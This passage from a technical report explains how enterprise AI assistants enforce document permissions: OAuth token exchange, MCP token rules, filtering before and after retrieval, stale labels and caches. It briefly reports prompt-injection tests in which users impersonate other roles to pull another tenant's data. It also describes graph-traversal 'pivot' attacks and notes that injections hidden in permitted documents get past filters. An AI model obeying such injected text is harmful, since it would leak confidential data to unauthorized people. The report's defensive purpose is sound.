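The rule makes the assistant less useful. An outside supplier may have no rights to any internal document, so without Alice's consent the assistant must draft its reply to the supplier without a price list or delivery schedule. Bhatt and colleagues don't measure how often the rule would leave an assistant with too little information. They describe the protection as provable, but it depends on accurate permission lists, and they leave the handling of wrong or changing lists to future work.

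### Models trained on restricted documents

A company can also fine-tune a model by continuing its training on the company's own documents. A retrieval check cannot withhold what the model has learned from those documents, so Bhatt and colleagues let a person use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document used to fine-tune it.

The company must then choose which documents and which people to combine. Suppose all 100 employees may read 40 handbook pages, and the 20 HR staff may also read 300 case notes. A model trained only on the handbook can serve everyone, giving 40 × 100 = 4,000 permitted pairs of document and reader. Training on the case notes as well gives 340 × 20 = 6,800 pairs, but only HR can use the model. One strategy Bhatt and colleagues propose is to choose the combination with the most pairs. Here that is the HR model, which Mara could not use.

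An exact search takes too much computation on large collections, so the paper uses a shortcut. For each distinct permission list, the method collects every document that everyone on the list may read, then adds anyone else who may read all of those documents. It keeps the combination with the most user-document pairs. If an administrator has already named the intended users, a single pass through the permission lists finds the documents.

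Microsoft offers a version of this selection in Copilot Tuning, a product that lets companies fine-tune models on their own data. The product applies it to the choice of training data, but the retrieval rule for email is only a proposal. For a conversation with several people, Bhatt and colleagues propose using only a model that every participant may use, or a general public model if none exists. Under their rule, an employee who loses access to one training document also loses access to the whole model, unless the company retrains it.

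### How Mara's rights reach the payroll system

The payroll system can apply Mara's rights only if it knows that the assistant is calling for her. OAuth, a widely used standard, handles this with access tokens, which an authorization server issues and a program presents to a service in place of the user's password. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define token exchange, in which a program trades one token for another that suits the next service. For Mara's payslip it could work like this:

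1. Mara signs in, and the authorization server issues the orchestrator a token that names her and is valid only at the assistant.
2. To fetch her payslip, the orchestrator sends the authorization server Mara's token, a token proving its own identity, the name of the payroll service and the permission it wants.
3. The authorization server validates both tokens and applies the company's policy on whether this assistant may act for Mara. Her token may already name the program she allows to do so.
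4. If the policy permits it, the authorization server issues a new token for the payroll service. In one example from Jones and colleagues, the new token lasts one minute.
5. The payroll service validates the token, checks the rights behind it and returns the payslip. The orchestrator adds the payslip to the context and keeps the token out of it.

The new token is typically a signed list of fields:

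| Field | Value for Mara's request | What the payroll service should do with it |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` (subject) | Mara | Apply Mara's rights |
| `act` (actor) | The HR assistant | Apply the assistant's limits as well |
| `aud` (audience) | The payroll service | Reject the token if it names any other service |
| `scope` | Read payslips | Refuse every other operation |
| `exp` (expiry) | One minute from now | Refuse the token after that |

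In OAuth, "audience" means the service that should accept a token, not the people in Mara's channel. The payroll service uses the subject and actor fields to look up *U* and *A*, and the scope is a rough version of *N*. The service still has to find the overlap itself. If it ignores the actor field, the assistant can do everything Mara may do within the scope.

Naming the agent is optional. If the orchestrator sends only Mara's token, the payroll service can't distinguish the assistant from Mara, which Jones and colleagues call impersonation. Its log might then show Mara opening payslips at three in the morning when it was the assistant that opened them. With delegation, the log names both, so an investigator can see that the assistant made the request.

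A token exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the company cancels Mara's login, the payroll token may keep working until it expires, unless the company's software passes the cancellation on. This is a good reason to prefer tokens that last a minute rather than a day.

The user's identity must come from the token, never from text the model writes. If the payroll tool takes an employee number as an argument, the service should compare it with the token's subject. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends storing work such as Mara's draft leave application under a key that combines the draft's identifier with the user ID from the verified token.

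### Why an agent should not pass on the user's token

An engineer could skip the exchange by having the MCP server accept Mara's payroll token and forward it unchanged. Model Context Protocol calls this "token passthrough" and explains why it is unsafe. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use the token at the others. The payroll service may treat the token as already validated by the MCP server, which only forwarded it. The payroll service's logs may show the wrong program as the source of the request. Someone with a stolen token could also take data out through the MCP server.

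Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the current MCP specification dated 28 July 2026, requires a client to name the server it wants to reach whenever it requests a token. The server must accept only tokens issued for its own use. If the server then calls another service, such as payroll, it needs a separate token from that service's authorization server and must not forward the one it received. Authorization servers should issue short-lived access tokens. The ban on forwarding tokens already appeared in Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025).

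These rules apply only to servers that use the optional authorization system in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The protocol's draft text from October 2026 also has clients start with few permissions and request more when a server refuses an operation. Each new request includes the permissions the client asked for earlier, so that the client doesn't lose them. Over an afternoon, the assistant's permissions can therefore grow to cover every task so far, while *N* covers only the current one. Starting a fresh authorization for each task would avoid this but would require more approval prompts.

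### Data from the wrong customer

A correct token doesn't ensure that a service returns the right customer's data. In May 2025, the project-management software company Asana released an MCP server that let AI tools query its customers' projects. On 4 June it discovered that users might have been able to see data from other organizations. In a notice quoted by the security company UpGuard, Asana attributed this to a bug in its code and said it had taken the server down after the discovery. According to UpGuard's timeline, the bug had probably been there since the release on 1 May.

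Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) gives Asana's estimate of about 1,000 affected customers. The data at risk included task details, comments and uploaded files. No outside attacker caused the exposure. UpGuard reports that Asana notified every customer with a user on the server, so the estimate probably counts possible exposures rather than confirmed leaks. Asana asked customers to search their logs for data that wasn't theirs, and the server was back online on 17 June, according to Mashable's *Asana bug in AI feature may have exposed data to other users* (2025).

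Whatever the bug was, the server could return another customer's tasks only because its own permissions covered them. Many services similarly use one program and one database account with broad access to serve all their customers. The program then has to include the customer's identity in every query, and a single query that omits it can expose another customer's data. If the database also enforced the separation between customers, it could block such a query.

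Security Boulevard also reports that the exposure was limited to information the MCP user had permission to access. If "MCP user" means the user whose data leaked, customers who had connected accounts with narrow permissions had less data at risk.

### When nobody is there to approve

Mara asks the assistant to file her childcare claim every month while she is on leave. By the second month her login has expired and she isn't there to renew it. In *The New MCP Roadmap*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) acknowledge that MCP authorization assumes a person who approves access in a browser, while agents increasingly act for users who aren't present.

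For such cases, Jones and colleagues allow the authorization server to issue a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that the agent uses to get new access tokens. The authorization server can refuse any renewal, for example because Mara has left the company. But the refresh token is itself a standing permission, and a thief could use it for as long as it lasts. In its roadmap, the Model Context Protocol project criticizes existing servers for relying on long-lived refresh tokens and on API keys that someone has pasted in.

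Other unattended jobs don't act for any user. An agent that compiles a monthly absence report for the HR department acts for the company, so it needs its own identity. Without *U*, only *A* and *N* limit its access, so both should be kept small, and a named employee should be responsible for the account. The rule for shared channels also applies to everyone on the report's distribution list.

An unattended agent may also find halfway through a task that it lacks a permission. MCP's draft text allows a client that acts on its own behalf to give up then. Giving up is the safe choice when nobody is available to approve more access, even though the report will be late.

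### When one agent delegates to another

Mara's assistant passes her question about state benefits to a second agent. To file claims, this agent may read

*B* = {leave policy, Mara's payslip, Mara's bank details, benefit rates}

A cautious rule would let rights only shrink along the chain, which gives *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *B* = {leave policy, Mara's payslip}. OAuth tokens don't guarantee this. The actor field can list earlier agents inside the current one, but Jones and colleagues require services to base access decisions only on the user and the current agent. The earlier names are there for information. The payroll service therefore checks

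*U* ∩ *B* = {leave policy, Mara's payslip, Mara's bank details}

and releases the bank details. If the benefits agent includes them in its summary, they enter the context of the assistant that the company had barred from reading them. To prevent this, the authorization server can limit each new token to what the previous agent was allowed.

That strict rule can stop an agent from doing its job. People often consult a specialist because the specialist is allowed to use records that they aren't, and the benefits agent can't file Mara's claim without her bank details. A company could let the agent use those details for the filing, then check its reply against *A* before the assistant receives it. The agent could then file the claim, but the company would have to check free text, which is much harder than comparing sets.

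The record of a chain can also be unreliable, because token exchange has no common rules for preserving and validating the list of agents from one exchange to the next. The draft *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap and proposes six formats, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose. Another draft, *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Zhu, Krishnan and Parecki, 2026), proposes a verifiable record of every delegation, intended to stop an agent from gaining rights along the way.

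### The state of the standards in 2026

By mid-June 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, had approved a method for carrying a user's identity and authorization across organizations, subject to a final revision, according to its OAuth working group's status page, *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)*. Two other methods were still drafts. Transaction tokens carry the user's identity through a series of internal services, and the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG) lets an application use proof of a user's login to obtain a token for another company's service. The page also listed more than a dozen individual proposals for agents, which anyone may submit and which have no official standing. In one of them, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) describes the current ways of representing who is acting for whom as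 inconsistent.

MCP already has an extension built on ID-JAG. In *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, Carleton (2026) announced in June that the extension, which has the same name, was stable and that its adopters included Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta. A company uses it to decide centrally which MCP servers its employees can reach, and employees get access at their first login without approving each server. This spares Mara a series of consent screens that she would probably click through, but an administrator's mistake affects all employees at once.

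Soria Parra and Delimarsky plan for the next MCP releases to include a standard way for servers to recognize agents, whether an agent uses its own identity or a user's. The plan includes token exchange; workload identity, which lets a cloud program prove what it is without a stored password; and proof of possession, which ties a token to a secret key so that a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

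In the United States, NIST asked for comments in February on a draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a talk scheduled for November. Until the drafts are finalized, companies whose agents call each other have to agree among themselves how a token should identify the user and every agent in between.

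## How are documents checked before they are retrieved?

A token that names Mara and her assistant identifies whose rights apply to a request. But search software ranks text by how well it matches the question, so those rights don't affect a document search unless someone builds them into it.

When a company makes its HR files searchable, software cuts each document into passages of a few hundred words. An embedding model turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar numbers. A vector database stores these lists. When Mara asks how much she will earn on parental leave, the same model turns her question into numbers, and the database returns the passages whose numbers are closest, whether or not she is allowed to read them.

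Arceo and Narsing allow a document to be retrieved only if it scores above the relevance cut-off θ and the access policy P permits the user to read it. In a shared channel, P must also account for every viewer's permissions and the assistant's own limits.

The order of the two tests matters in practice because a search returns a fixed number of best matches rather than everything above θ. A pre-filter applies permissions inside the search, so it returns the best matches Mara may read. If permissions are applied afterwards, by a post-filter, it can only choose among the passages the search returned.

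### Labels on every passage

Systems usually store permissions alongside each passage. During ingestion, when a document is added to the index, software copies the document's access list onto every passage. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes such a design for SharePoint, the company's document-sharing product. The design writes each document's permissions into fields of the search index, and the search filters on those fields. The filter uses the fixed identifiers that the company directory assigns rather than names, because a person's name can change and two people can share one.

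When the user asks her question, the orchestrator takes her identifier from the verified token, looks up her groups, and limits the search to passages whose labels contain her identifier or that of at least one of her groups.

Labels are easy to check, but changing them takes a lot of work. If the leave policy is split into 100 passages, each passage has its own copy of the access list, and opening the policy to contractors means rewriting all 100 copies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls label filtering brittle for this reason where policies are complex or change. If nobody updates a label, the filter also applies an old rule.

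Some systems instead try to infer what is confidential from the wording. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of RAG defenses, cites a confidentiality filter whose recall fell to 74 per cent when users did not name the project they were asking about. A copied access list gives the same result however Mara phrases her question.

### Filtering inside the search

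With labels in place, the orchestrator can send the permission condition to the database along with the question, a technique called predicate pushdown. If the assistant requests ten passages, it gets the ten best matches that Mara may read, or fewer if there aren't ten. Even the best matches may not be useful, so the relevance cut-off θ still matters. Without it, the model might use the parking rules to answer a question about leave pay.

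A company can also give each group of readers its own index, so that a search on Mara's behalf never includes the payroll officers' passages. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates this separation as strong protection for the most sensitive material, but it requires copying shared documents and merging results from several indexes. Giving every possible audience its own index can also become impractical, since ten teams can form 1,023 different audiences. The book's example, a system for insurance claims, uses labels for most files and a separate index for the restricted class, with a post-filter after the label check.

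### Letting the database apply the rule

Ordinary databases can now search embeddings too. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, an extension called pgvector lets one query combine the permission test with the ranking:

```
SELECT passage FROM hr_files
WHERE 'mara-id' = ANY(permitted_users)
ORDER BY embedding <=> question_embedding
LIMIT 10;
```

The second line is the entitlement check. If a programmer forgets it, the query still runs but searches the whole collection. Row-level security removes this risk by attaching the condition to the table, so the database adds it to every query.

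This protection can fail in two common ways. PostgreSQL doesn't apply these policies to administrators or, by default, to the account that owns the table, and applications often connect through the owner's account. The application also has to pass the user's identity to the database with each request. If it reuses a connection without resetting that identity, Mara's search may run with the previous user's rights.

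Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, compared a split design with a single database on 50,000 documents from 20 tenants. The split design kept embeddings and permission data in separate tables, and application code merged the results. In a simulation of bugs in that code, two of 1,000 queries (0.2 per cent) leaked another tenant's data. The single database leaked no data.

The researchers simulated the bugs behind the two leaks, so the leaks show what happens when an application's filter fails, but not how often real filters fail. The example query in their paper includes its permission conditions in the query text, where a programmer could leave them out. Only a policy on the database table fully supports their statement that nobody can forget the filter.

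Filtering made the searches faster, if anything. With conditions on tenant and category, the single database took a median of 0.46 milliseconds, against 1.77 for the split design. Without conditions, the two were about equally fast. But Budigi and Sirigiri did not measure whether the filtered searches found everything they should have. They used pgvector 0.6.0, which searches its approximate index for nearby passages first and then applies the conditions to those. Filtering inside the database therefore doesn't always happen before ranking, and a query for ten passages can return fewer. Later versions can keep scanning until they have enough.

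For collections of hundreds of millions of documents, Budigi and Sirigiri suggest moving older documents to a specialized vector database that does little filtering. This saves time on documents such as old product manuals, but an old salary spreadsheet is still confidential, so the system still has to check permissions after the move.

### Permissions stored as relationships

Labels record the outcome of the company's access rules for each passage. A relationship service, built on the model of Google's Zanzibar, stores the facts behind the outcome and works it out on request. Auth0, which sells one, describes each fact as a tuple of user, relation and object. Three such facts could give Mara the leave policy:

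- Mara is a member of the logistics team.
- Members of the logistics team are viewers of the staff policies folder.
- The staff policies folder is the parent of the leave policy.

The service finds a chain of facts linking Mara to the document and returns "allowed". When she moves to another team, an administrator deletes the first fact. She then loses access to every file she could see only through logistics, without anyone having to change the passages.

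OpenFGA, an open-source service of this kind, can filter documents before or after the search. A ListObjects call returns every document Mara may view, and the orchestrator passes their identifiers to the vector database as a pre-filter. A BatchCheck call takes documents the search already found and returns a decision for each. Pinecone's *RAG with Access Control* shows both approaches with SpiceDB, another open-source service modeled on Zanzibar.

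OpenFGA recommends the list for users who have access to relatively few documents. Sending 200 document identifiers with every search is easy, but if Mara can read 20 per cent of half a million documents, her list has 100,000 entries. In that case group labels work better, since a search with her identifier and a dozen groups needs only 13 values.

A company that uses a relationship service such as OpenFGA still has to copy permissions into it for documents that come from Google Drive or SharePoint, and keep those copies in sync with the source.

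### Filtering after the search

OpenFGA calls post-filtering the most common approach, and it is easy to add to an existing search. The search returns candidate documents without checking permissions. The orchestrator then sends their identifiers to the permission service, drops the documents Mara may not view, and puts the rest into the prompt. In OpenFGA's example, a search finds three documents for a user called Carl, who may view only the roadmap, so the model receives only the roadmap.

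Carl's search found three documents, but only one remained after the permission check. To make up for such losses, OpenFGA advises fetching two or three times as many candidates as the application needs. That may be too few if the user can read only a small share of the collection.

Suppose the assistant needs ten passages, Mara is allowed to read 20 per cent of the collection, and her permissions are unrelated to what matches her question. If the orchestrator fetches 30 passages, the filter leaves 0.2 × 30 = 6 on average. To get ten on average, the orchestrator must fetch 10 / 0.2 = 50.

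Even 50 candidates can be too few, because an average of ten that Mara can open means that many searches yield fewer. The results below assume that each candidate independently has a one-in-five chance of being open to her.

| Passages fetched | Average number Mara may read | Chance of at least ten | Hidden share above which the search runs short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | almost none | 0% |
| 30 | 6 | 6% | 67% |
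| 50 | 10 | 56% | 80% |
| 75 | 15 | 95% | 87% |

The last column comes from a general rule. Let *k* be the number of passages wanted and α the over-fetch factor, so the search returns a pool of α*k* candidates. If the filter hides a share *h* of the pool, (1 − *h*)α*k* passages remain. This is less than *k* exactly when

*h* > 1 − 1/α

Fetching three times as many passages as needed leaves enough only if the filter removes no more than two thirds of them. Mara's filter removes four fifths on average, which would leave about three fifths of the number needed.

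The orchestrator has to fetch more passages when more people will see the answer. If Mara asks in a channel where only 10 per cent of the collection is open to every member, it has to fetch 100 passages to expect ten it can use.

Checking more candidates takes more permission decisions, but not many more requests. According to OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, one BatchCheck request can hold up to 50 checks by default, enough for Mara's 50 passages. Several passages often come from the same document, which the orchestrator needs to check only once.

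### Why sensitive questions come back short

The 20 per cent is an average over the whole collection, and the share Mara can read varies with the question. If she asks when the canteen opens, she may be able to read nearly everything that matches. The passages closest to a question about leave pay are payslips, case notes and last year's payments, most of which she isn't allowed to read. If she is allowed to read only 5 per cent of the passages near that question, fetching 50 leaves 2.5 on average, and the orchestrator would need to fetch 200 to expect ten.

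*Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such clustering. Its system hid passages because nobody had vetted them yet, not because a user lacked permission, but both kinds of filter reduce the number of results in the same way. In each test the system hid 30 per cent of the collection and fetched twice as many passages as it needed, so a search returned too few when the filter hid more than half of those fetched.

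With passages hidden at random, 0.7 per cent of searches ran short. When the hidden passages were clustered by meaning, 8 per cent did, although the median pool still had 30 per cent hidden. The increase came from the worst pools, where the hidden share at the 95th percentile rose from 47 to 58 per cent, past the halfway mark. In a third test, Xu and colleagues hid passages that matched the test questions, and 26 per cent of searches ran short. They designed that test as a worst case, but an HR assistant comes close to it, because employees ask about pay and the pay files are restricted.

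Fetching four times as many passages as needed ended the shortfalls in all three tests. That would not be enough for Mara, because her filter hides far more than 30 per cent. A company should therefore set α by the share of passages hidden on its most sensitive topics rather than the average share. The orchestrator can also repeat a search with a larger pool until it has enough passages. These repeats need a limit because Mara may have fewer than ten readable passages on a subject.

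Even a filtered result can reveal restricted information. If the assistant tells Mara that it found 50 passages about redundancies in logistics but may show her only two, she learns that there are 48 others she isn't allowed to see. The orchestrator should not disclose how many passages it dropped.

Arceo and Narsing found a much steeper loss as the collection grew. They post-filtered with a fivefold pool and measured recall, which here is the share of relevant passages that appeared in a search's top five results. No forbidden passages got through, but recall fell from 1.0 with 100 passages in the collection to 0.1 with 1,000, 0.01 with 10,000 and 0.002 with 50,000.

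By the formula, a fivefold pool runs short only when the filter hides more than 80 per cent of it, so other tenants' passages must have filled nearly all of the pool in the larger collections, which is a severe case. If a user's share of the collection near each question stays the same as the collection grows, the hidden share of the pool should stay about the same too. A software supplier that keeps adding customers to one index is worse off, because each customer's share shrinks. Arceo and Narsing report that databases with predicate pushdown keep perfect recall at every size, and recommend them for production use.

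### What the check stops and what it costs

Arceo and Narsing's main test used three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal departments) with 100 documents each and some overlap in topics. They sent 300 probes in which a user from one department asked for another's documents, and counted a leak whenever the search returned at least one unauthorized passage. They ran the probes with and without the permission check, and with the orchestrator on either the client (the user's side) or the server.

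Searches without the check had a leak rate of 98 to 100 per cent. With the check, no probe leaked, wherever the orchestrator ran. When the orchestrator runs on the client, however, this protection depends on the client calling the checked search. An altered client can call the unchecked one and leak nearly everything, so Arceo and Narsing put both the orchestrator and the check on the server.

The system checks permissions twice. Before the search, it checks whether the user may use the document store. Afterwards, it filters the individual passages, even if the database has already done so. According to the paper, leakage must be zero if the login system identifies the tenant correctly, the ownership labels are right and the database applies its filters faithfully. The 300 probes therefore tested for flaws in the code. None found a leak, but that result is still compatible with a leak rate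 of up to about 1 per cent. A test on 300 invented documents also can't show whether a company's own labels are right.

The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search. Contacting the login server took about 14 of those, finding the right store took 5, and the policy decision took less than 1. The model took 3 to 7 seconds through an outside service and about 450 milliseconds on the researchers' own hardware, so Mara would not notice the delay from the check. She might notice the move to the server, which added around 3 seconds when the system waited for the complete answer before showing anything.

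Arceo and Narsing conclude that the check doesn't reduce the number of requests a system can handle, but their results were mixed. At 25 simultaneous requests, the client version handled 5.4 requests per second without the check and 4.2 with it, while the server version rose from 2.2 to 2.6. Response times from the outside model service varied a lot, which could account for both changes.

The check also improved the search results. In a separate test with artificial embeddings, the share of relevant passages among the top five rose from 20 to 43 per cent, and the first result was now always relevant. Without the check, other tenants' documents had taken up places that the user's own documents could have filled.

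Arceo and Narsing also tested 90 prompt injections, in which a user tried to persuade the system to reveal another tenant's data, for example by impersonating someone with a different role. None leaked data when the permission check was in place, but without it 72 did when the orchestrator ran on the client and 56 when it ran on the server. The check compares identifiers and labels, which the wording of a question can't change.

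The attacks leaked unauthorized passages less often than plain questions, which leaked them almost every time. These passages were retrieved because they matched the topic, and the attackers' extra text seems only to have made the match worse. The attacker in these tests was the person typing, so the result doesn't cover instructions hidden in a document that the user is allowed to read, since such a document passes the filter.

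Liu and colleagues warn that researchers in this field nearly always test their own defenses. They had little concern about independence in only one of the 118 studies they reviewed. Arceo and Narsing evaluated their own proposed designs, as did Budigi and Sirigiri. There is little doubt about the direction of their results, since a search that ignores permissions will return forbidden documents, but the exact percentages depend on the collections they built.

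### What it means to expose a document

Liu and colleagues write that fetching passages first and checking permissions afterwards exposes unauthorized context in 86.1 per cent of queries. The figure comes from a 2026 experiment by Rohith Namboothiri. "Exposes" could refer to any of three very different failures: the search returned a forbidden passage, the model received it, or the user saw it in the answer.

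The survey's appendix defines the 86.1 per cent figure as a "structural leak rate", which counts unauthorized passages that the search retrieved. Answers leaked less often, and the survey reports that a keyword test found forbidden material in 41.3 and 29.5 per cent of them. All three rates fell to zero when the system checked authorization before retrieval.

This measure counts a leak whenever the search returns forbidden passages, even if a post-filter then removes them all. The 86.1 per cent therefore doesn't mean that post-filtering shows users forbidden text in most queries. In Mara's example, on average 40 of the 50 passages fetched are closed to her, so nearly every search would count as a leak. The leaked answers must have a different cause, because a model can't repeat a passage that was removed before the prompt. In those tests, forbidden text had reached the model.

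Whether the model receives forbidden passages depends on where the filter runs. Suppose a search returns 50 passages and the user isn't allowed to see 40 of them. If the orchestrator drops those 40 before it builds the prompt, the model never receives them. If it sends all 50 and then removes forbidden sentences from the answer, the answer may still rely on a forbidden document, such as a payslip, without quoting it. Engineers call the first arrangement "post-retrieval" filtering and sometimes call the second "post-generation" filtering. A company buying a product that "filters results" should ask the vendor which arrangement it uses.

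Even a correctly placed filter leaves forbidden text in the orchestrator for a moment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes post-filtering as the weakest of the common designs because, if the filter fails, nothing else keeps the passage from the model. The text can also leak before it reaches the filter. A debugging log may record all 50 passages. Many systems use a second model, called a reranker, to sort the candidates more carefully, and if an outside company runs it, that company receives all 50. The orchestrator can avoid most of this by having the search return only document identifiers and scores, then fetching a passage's text only after its document passes the check.

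Namboothiri proposes a stricter rule, authorization-first retrieval, which uses permissions to select the candidate documents before the search compares any of them with the question. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues for the same order and says deterministic software outside the model should make the decision. Under this rule, post-filtering (removing unauthorized results after the search) cannot be the main defense, even if the model never sees the removed text.

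Filtering by permission before the search is a good rule for payroll records. For a collection that nearly everyone may read, a post-filter, which checks permissions after the search, loses few passages and can use current permissions, while a label is only as current as its last update. The two methods also work well together. A pre-filter on labels keeps most forbidden passages out of the pool, and a live check of the few that remain can catch outdated labels.

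### Passages found by following links

A check on the search covers only what the search returns. Some systems then use a knowledge graph, a map of the people, projects and events that the documents mention, to add passages connected to the first results. Mara's search might return a team announcement that she is allowed to read and that names Omar. The system then follows the link from Omar's name and adds his absence record, which the check didn't cover.

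Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, shows that combining vector search with graph traversal leaks data that a vector search alone would not. The leak happens during the traversal, even when the user is allowed to read every passage the vector search returned. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a remedy, which is to check authorization again at each hop through the graph. Liu and colleagues report that Thornton's defense reduced the risk of a leak from 0.95 to zero on three collections.

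Many orchestrators load the passages before and after a match to give the model more context. These passages usually come from the same document and have the same access list, but an attachment may have a different one. If a leave policy links to a spreadsheet of last year's payments, the orchestrator needs a separate access decision before opening the spreadsheet.

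## What happens when document permissions are stale, missing or lost in copies?

Software decides whether someone can access a linked spreadsheet by checking the list of people who may open it. The original list is stored in the same system as the file, but search software usually works from a copy. If the copy is out of date or incomplete, even a bug-free check gives the wrong answer.

### How permissions get into the index

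Microsoft describes a design for SharePoint that copies each document's access list into the search index. A SharePoint file can inherit permissions from its folder or site, but a search index has no such hierarchy, so the ingestion pipeline has to work out each document's final list before copying it.

Some permissions can get lost at this step because Microsoft's sample code collects grants to individual users and groups but skips anything else in SharePoint's reply. Someone with another kind of grant could open the file in SharePoint but wouldn't find it through the assistant, which is inconvenient but doesn't expose any data.

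The pipeline needs read access to everything it indexes. Microsoft provides a permission that starts with no access and lets administrators add one site at a time, whereas a broader permission would open every site in the company. The narrow permission also limits the damage from incorrect labels, because documents on sites the pipeline can't read never enter the index.

### Four hours with an old label

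Suppose Mara has been helping her manager, Ines, with a reorganization and can read the staffing plan, which lists the jobs the company intends to cut. At 09:00 she leaves the project, and Ines removes her from the plan's access list. The index copies permissions once a day, at 13:00.

| Time | What happens | Does SharePoint let Mara read the plan? | Does the index label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:50 | Mara is still on the project | Yes | Yes |
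| 09:00 | Ines removes her from the access list | No | Yes |
| 10:30 | Mara asks which logistics jobs will change, and passages from the plan enter the context | No | Yes |
| 13:00 | The pipeline copies the new permissions | No | No |
| 13:10 | Mara asks a follow-up question, and the orchestrator resends the 10:30 passages with the conversation | No | No |

Mara kept her access for four more hours because of the old label. With a daily sync, the delay can reach 24 hours plus the pipeline's run time, and it averages about 12 hours if changes happen evenly through the day. By 13:10 the search gives the right result, but the conversation still contains the plan. To prevent this, the orchestrator can keep each passage's document identifier in the history and use it to check access again before every call.

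New permissions also take effect late. A colleague who joins the project at 09:00 can't find the plan until 13:00. Unlike Mara, he has a reason to report the problem.

The delay also depends on how Mara got her access. If the label names a reorganization group and Ines removes Mara from that group, the label doesn't need updating. The next search will exclude the plan if the orchestrator looks up Mara's groups again. If it instead uses the groups listed in a login token issued at 08:30, she keeps her old access until the token expires.

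### Shortening the delay

Microsoft recommends syncing more often for more sensitive material. It also suggests starting a new ingestion run when SharePoint sends a webhook, an automatic notification that something has changed. Mara's four hours would then shrink to the time the pipeline needs to process the change.

If a notification is lost, the old label stays in place, so the company still needs the scheduled sync as a backup. A single notification can also require many updates. For example, removing Mara from a folder of 2,000 documents with 100 passages each means rewriting 200,000 labels.

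Another remedy is to check permissions live at the source. Suppose the filtered search returns ten passages from six documents. Before loading any text, the orchestrator uses Mara's delegated access to check in SharePoint whether she may open each document. At 10:30, SharePoint would deny access to the staffing plan. This takes six small requests, however large the collection is. Microsoft warns against filtering results after retrieval, but this check runs after the label filter, so it handles only documents that Mara could read at the last sync.

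A live check can't help the colleague who joined at 09:00, because the label filter has already removed the plan from his results. The live check also depends on SharePoint being available. During an outage, the orchestrator must either withhold the documents or rely on the old labels. It should withhold payroll files and staffing plans. For the staff handbook, a daily sync is probably enough. Microsoft's customer accepted a limited delay after considering how sensitive its documents were.

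### Documents with no label

Sometimes the index has no permission data for a document, perhaps because the pipeline failed halfway or the file came from an older system. Liu and colleagues tested this case on 192 Wikipedia and scientific documents. They removed 12.5 per cent of the permission labels and had the system either admit unlabeled documents (fail open) or withhold them (fail closed). They also tested the system with wrong labels.

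The ranges below cover four small models. Copying means an answer repeated at least 20 tokens in a row from a forbidden document. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of a correct one, on questions the user was entitled to ask.

| Permission labels | Forbidden documents admitted | Forbidden documents copied | Answer quality (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0% | 0% | 0.250–0.369 |
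| Some missing, fail open | 12.5% | 9.4–12.5% | 0.252–0.369 |
| Some missing, fail closed | 0% | 0% | 0.226–0.349 |
| Some wrong | 12.5% | 0–12.5% | 0.241–0.350 |

With the fail-open rule, the models copied from at least three quarters of the forbidden documents that got through. The fail-closed rule stopped the copying entirely, and answer quality dropped by about 0.02 at both ends of the range. If one question in eight had lost its document and scored zero, the range would have fallen further, to between 0.219 and 0.323. The models apparently recovered some of the lost quality by using other passages or their training.

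A small average loss can still be serious for the person asking. If the leave policy has no label, every employee who asks about leave gets a worse answer. The assistant may find nothing and say so, or it may find last year's edition, which does have a label, and give Mara the wrong number of weeks. In a real company, missing labels are unlikely to be spread evenly, because one failed import can leave a whole subject unlabeled. The pipeline should therefore report unlabeled documents to an administrator, who can repair the labels.

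Failing closed doesn't protect against wrong labels, because the software can't tell them from correct ones. Whether it protects against missing labels depends on how the engineer writes the filter. Microsoft's filter hides a document with an empty label, because the label lists neither the user nor any of her groups. A filter that hides only documents marked "restricted" would let an unmarked payslip through. Documents meant for everyone need a public label, or the software can't distinguish them from documents whose permissions it failed to read.

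### Summaries and saved answers

Copies can lose their permissions even when every document has a correct label. Each passage of a document has its own label, so a sync that stops after updating 60 of 100 passages leaves the other 40 with the old label. The pipeline should mark the document as unavailable until it has updated every passage.

Summaries need their own access labels. Microsoft's customer wanted briefings tailored to several groups of users and drawn from many SharePoint files. Each finished briefing is a new document with no access list in SharePoint. If a briefing on summer staffing uses the team rota and absence records that only Ines and HR may read, only they should see the briefing.

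That list also has to change when the sources' permissions change. If Ines moves to another department and loses access to the absence records, she should lose the briefing too. If the software kept no record of the sources, the company can delete the briefing and generate a new one from documents the reader is currently allowed to see.

An answer cache saves the reply to a question and reuses it when someone asks the same thing. Suppose Ines asks who in logistics is on sick leave, and Mara asks the same question an hour later. The application gives Mara the answer it saved for Ines, without running the search or its permission filter. Keeping a separate cache for each user prevents this, but an answer saved for Mara at 08:50 may still quote the staffing plan after the index has removed her access.

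The application can store the identifiers of the source documents with each cached answer and check the user's rights to all of them before reusing the answer. It can also make cached answers expire quickly. If the company allows at most four hours for permission changes to take effect, the cache's lifetime counts toward those four hours.

### Documents that survive deletion

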